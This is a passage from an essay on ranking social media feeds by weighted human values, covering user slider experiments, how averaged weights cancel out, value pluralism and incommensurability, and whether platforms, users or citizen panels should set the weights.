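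| Cheerful | 22 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Equality | 16 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Individualism | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| A world at peace | 17 | 18 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Collectivism | 15 | 19 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Adherence to norms | 5 | 18 | −0.30 | 0.06 |

People with a single list gave much more weight to peace and equality than people with the full library did. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more values to choose from can replace a broad value with more specific ones, such as equality with tolerance and compassion. That would explain why people ignore a value, but not why 18 of 44 lowered the weight on peace. The introductory page may have influenced people's choices, as the researchers acknowledge. It showed everyone with the full library five values, including peace and collectivism, and let them raise, lower or skip each one.

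The groups were small, and the researchers compared all 78 values without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about four significant differences, but they found 18, so some of the effect is probably real, and whoever designs the list has some influence over the weights.

Every list also leaves values out. In the single-list groups, 84 answers named a missing value, and the researchers found counterparts for 55 of them in the full library. The unmatched values included great wealth and specific identities such as queerness. Schwartz's list of 19 values is shorter than the library but does include wealth, under the name "resources".

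The names of the values may also affect how people weight them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave several of Schwartz's categories simpler titles after consulting a cultural psychologist, such as "Personal Growth" for self-enhancement and "Respect" for interpersonal conformity. People may give more weight to respect than to conformity even when the definition is the same. Researchers could test this by randomly varying only the titles.

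### When opposite weights cancel out

The mean weight for peace is almost exactly what one gets by counting each person who turned it up as +1, each person who turned it down as −1 and everyone else as 0:

(17 − 18) ÷ 44 = −0.02

Of the 44 people, 35 had a preference about peace, but the average is about what it would be if nobody had one. Opposing preferences cancel out like this whenever the groups holding them are equal in size. If half of a platform's users give tradition a weight of +1 and the other half −1, the average is 0, and tradition has no effect on the ranking.

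When some users want more of a value in a shared feed and others want less, an average weight near 0 may be a tolerable compromise, since neither side gets its way. But that average is easy to mistake for indifference, and a platform that shortened its list by dropping values with an average weight near 0 would remove some of the values people disagree about most.

A small majority can have a large effect on the feed. If 55% of users choose +1 for tradition and 45% choose −1, the mean weight is 0.10. If every other value averages 0, the recommender ranks the whole feed by tradition, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Using the median instead gives a weight of 1, which is the majority's choice. Publishing the spread of the weights beside the average would at least show which values divide users.

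### What a slider setting means

People who turned down the slider for peace may just want fewer posts about conflicts, and probably don't favour war. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.39 between people's slider settings and the values they hold in life. The correlation was positive for 44 of the 47 people, but a correlation of 0.39 means that people's values account for only about 15% of the variation in their settings, so other reasons like this one could also have affected what they chose.

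People's own values therefore influence their settings, but so do the platform and the type of account. The researchers also asked 13 people to think aloud while they used the sliders. One valued the preservation of nature but turned that slider down, because they thought people on X would "amplify the worst part of it". Some wanted value controls for a personal account but saw little use for them on a professional one. A platform that set weights from a questionnaire about people's general values would often get them wrong, so it should ask people what they want in a particular feed.

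### Value pluralism

Even if everybody stated their considered values, there might be no correct set of weights. Value pluralism holds that there are several basic values, which can conflict and may have no common measure. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, and Williams (1998), in *Berlin, Isaiah (1909–97)*, suggests that it may be his most original contribution to philosophy. Berlin held that values necessarily conflict, and argued for this through historical examples rather than a precise theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* notes that his account contains many ambiguities.

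Monism, the opposing view, holds that there is only one ultimate value, such as pleasure or well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains, monists can accept that friendship and knowledge are good, but only because they contribute to that value. A feed with 19 sliders therefore doesn't commit its designers to pluralism, because a monist could offer the same sliders as ways to increase well-being.

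Pluralists point to the regret that can follow a correct choice. A woman who rightly turns down a promotion so she can nurse her father may still regret the work she gave up. If achievement and caring were only different amounts of one thing, it would be odd to regret choosing more of it.

Pluralism also differs from relativism, the view that all value systems are equally valid. In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) says that pluralists accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist could therefore refuse to add cruelty to a library of values, no matter how many users asked for it.

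### Adding values that have no common measure

A weighted sum seems to assume that values share a common measure, which many pluralists deny. If caring has a weight of 1 and tradition 0.5, two points of tradition always make up for one point of caring. This fixed exchange rate looks like a common measure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes incommensurable items as ones that "lack a common measure".

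The formula also assumes that for any two posts, either one ranks higher or they tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Its example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

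The same test works on posts. Suppose a man's account of giving his brother a kidney scores 6 for caring, and a woman's account of restoring her village's bell tower scores 6 for tradition. If all the weights are 1, the posts tie. An extra point for dependability puts the kidney post ahead, but a reader who couldn't choose between the posts before may still be unable to.

Some philosophers think that in such cases one option is better but we don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, so there is no definite answer. Chang argues that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On any of these views, a weight of exactly 0.5 would be hard to justify.

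Simple addition has other problems. Adding more of a good thing can make the whole worse, as when extra pleasure unbalances a life. The formula scores each post separately, so the twentieth post about caring counts as much as the first. One value may also outrank any amount of another. Weights can express this when scores have a maximum. With scores from 0 to 6, a weight of 7 for caring and 1 for tradition lets one extra point of caring outweigh any amount of tradition. The sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built can't do this because their most unequal positive weights are 1 and 0.25. With those weights, six points of tradition (1.5) outweigh one point of caring (1).

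One reply is that a feed has to show posts in some order, and that order need not rank them by worth. Sorting by date or at random also puts some posts above others. A weight of 0.5 can mean that the user wants some of this value in the feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons usually concern a particular respect. Two posts of incommensurable worth may therefore be easy to compare as things to read over breakfast. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) goes further and defends the possibility of justified choices between options that can't be compared.

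This reply works well when users set their own weights, but it is weaker when a platform sets them for a hundred million people. Users whose posts rank low lose readers, and the need for some order doesn't justify the particular order the platform chose. If no set of weights is uniquely correct, it matters more who has the authority to choose them.

### Leaving it to the platform

Platforms already control most people's rankings, and there are good reasons for them to keep some of that power. Few users change the defaults, so someone has to choose them well. A platform can also consider how a feed affects people other than the viewer, such as the neighbours of a man who enjoys posts that encourage violence against them.

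The main objection is to the concentration of power. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive should decide which of a society's values count most. They also point out that Meta has said amplifying political content is not a goal of Threads, its text-based social network. Users had no vote on that choice, which may make the feed more pleasant but can also leave voters less informed.

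A platform that promotes caring because it believes caring is good for people is paternalistic, even if the belief is right. Its defenders can reply that engagement ranking already influences what people read without asking them, and that explicit weights are easier to dispute. That is a good argument for publishing the weights, but it doesn't show that the company should choose them. Bernstein and colleagues say that publishing them might make the ranking easier to game.

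A government could use the same method to promote obedience and bury dissent. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn of this and suggest two protections. People could re-rank their feeds privately on their own devices, and outsiders could audit platforms by using value classifiers to detect which values they amplify. Both are useful but limited. An audit can expose manipulation but can't stop it. Re-ranking can't restore posts that the platform never sent, and Kolluri and colleagues note that the phone apps of large platforms generally don't allow such changes to the feed.

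In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might limit government control over the values in a ranking. Bernstein and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether it would let the government influence those values at all and whether a platform's choice of values is itself protected speech.

Weinstock suggests that if a society can contain very different but equally permissible ways of life, this might justify keeping particular ideas of the good life out of public policy. This moral argument from pluralism counts strongly against a government-imposed weight for tradition, but less against a rule that ranks threats of violence lower, because people with very different ways of life have reason to support such a rule.

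### Letting each user choose

If users set their own weights, they don't have to agree on one set. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that this treats people as autonomous and respects both their freedom to listen and their right not to be made to listen. A single central weight for accuracy would not suit everyone, because some users want no unreliable posts at all, while others want to see the false claims their relatives are reading so that they can discuss those claims with them.

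The main worry is that people will filter out values they don't share, creating what Kolluri and colleagues call a "values-based filter bubble". Because values correlate with political views, a feed that favours one side's values may also favour its politics.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that engagement ranking may already have made everyone's feed similar by promoting individualistic values, although the later audit of X found that its ranking amplified conservation values most. They also say that there is little strong evidence that social media cause filter bubbles, and cite research in which social media users saw more political news from the other side than non-users did. Value controls might even help people see opposing views, and one participant hoped the sliders would bring up such views without showing them "in such a monstrous way". But the cited research is about ordinary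 feeds, whose users couldn't turn a value all the way down, so it provides little evidence of what people would do with sliders over several months.

The researchers also suggest limiting how far users can change their feeds. For instance, a platform could keep each person's exposure to achievement between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all users. Someone who set achievement to −1 would still see about as much of it as a user at the 10th percentile. Somebody would have to choose these percentiles, and the limit would protect less if most people turned achievement down, because the 10th percentile would fall too.

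Another concern is choice overload. Some participants with 19 sliders complained of "too many options", while some who could change only two or five found it hard to leave values out. Ratings of difficulty didn't differ significantly between the groups. However, each group had only about 40 people, who were paid to use the controls, so the ratings don't show how ordinary users would cope.

Alexandria starts with five values and then suggests ten more that resemble the ones the user has picked. This makes choosing easier, but it steers people towards values similar to their first choices. Including a few dissimilar values among the suggestions would reduce that effect.

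### Asking a representative panel

A panel of ordinary users could set the defaults and limits. Its members wouldn't profit from the time people spend on the platform, and they could represent the many users who never open the settings. They could also hear evidence about effects on other people, which users adjusting their own feeds have little reason to consider. Bernstein and colleagues suggest combining democratic participation with a bill of rights, but they don't test such a panel or describe how it would work.

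The members would still disagree about weights. Averaging their answers would remove contested values from the ranking, and voting could let the majority win on every value. A bill of rights could limit the majority's power, for example by forbidding weights that push down posts because of the author's religion.

A random panel may also leave out small groups. If 2% of users belong to a religious minority, a panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 12 has a 78% chance. Organisers could reserve seats for the groups they think of, and the panel could invite written objections from other groups before it adopts the weights.

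The list of values needs a similar procedure. Kolluri and colleagues describe two models from open-source software. A steering committee could review each proposed value, or anyone could add a value that follows a set of basic rules. They imagine a "marketplace of values" in which communities propose values and other people subscribe to them.

Letting anyone contribute categories would quickly fill gaps, such as the lack of a category for queerness. It would also let a group publish a value called "decency" whose definition gives low scores to posts by gay couples. A committee therefore seems safer for categories that affect the default feed, while open contribution is reasonable for categories that people have to select themselves. Even then, someone should check that each definition matches its title. Kolluri and colleagues leave open who the moderators should be.

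### Promoting posts that opposed groups approve of

Bridging avoids the need to agree on a list of values by promoting posts that people on opposite sides approve of. Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post Q | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two posts have the same average, but a ranking that uses the lower of the two groups' figures puts post Q first. Under that ranking, a post needs some support from both groups to reach the top. Stray and colleagues used a version of this idea in Diverse Approval, with a language model's predictions in place of real approval. They describe their rankers as attempts to create "impartial mediators".

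Such a rule is impartial between the two groups in the sense that swapping their names wouldn't change the ranking, but it isn't neutral about values, because it favours agreement over dissent. A small religious group's complaint about police harassment may win little approval from either large party, even if it is justified, while a puppy photo may please both.

The choice of groups matters as well. A ranking that bridges Democrats and Republicans can promote a post that both parties like but that insults immigrants. MySky's makers plan to let the divisions vary by place, but someone still has to identify which divisions matter.

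Stray and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement and conflict are basic features of democracy and aren't necessarily harmful. They use "prosocial" to describe behaviour meant to benefit others and strengthen relationships, which is itself a value. A supporter of bridging can reply that opposed groups may accept this value for different reasons, much as opponents in a debate accept its rules. This is a fair argument for giving cross-group approval some weight in disputes between large groups, but a poor one for making it the only way to reach an audience, since minorities often need attention before they can win approval.

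### Readers outside the United States

Most of the evidence on value-ranked feeds comes from Americans. The people who rated posts for the 19 Schwartz values were American, and so were the participants in the main experiments with sliders and bridging. Kolluri and colleagues count 23 of Alexandria's 78 values as coming from the list based on Chinese posts and replies, but only US residents rated the posts used to test the classifier.

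Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may prioritise different values or respond differently to the ranking, and that Schwartz's categories may not fully capture some culture-specific values. Disagreements over categories, labels and weights could therefore look different in another country. Users there might want a separate category for duty to one's parents. A reader there might see respect in a post where an American rater sees servility. Even if both see respect, they may want different amounts of it.

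A platform could hire annotators in each country, but some from each country would need to label the same translated posts. Otherwise the platform couldn't tell whether posts in one country express more caring or its annotators use the category more freely. The nine-language collection described earlier, built by separate teams, showed how large such differences can be. The platform would also have to ask local users how to weight the categories, because better labels wouldn't show how much caring they want to see. Bridging would need different groups in countries with several large parties, or where religion or language divides people more than party does.

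Under local control, a government that appoints the panel adapting the categories could define "societal security" so that criticism of officials scores low, and then demand a high weight for that category. A platform could reduce this risk by choosing panel members at random, publishing the definitions and letting users switch the weights off.
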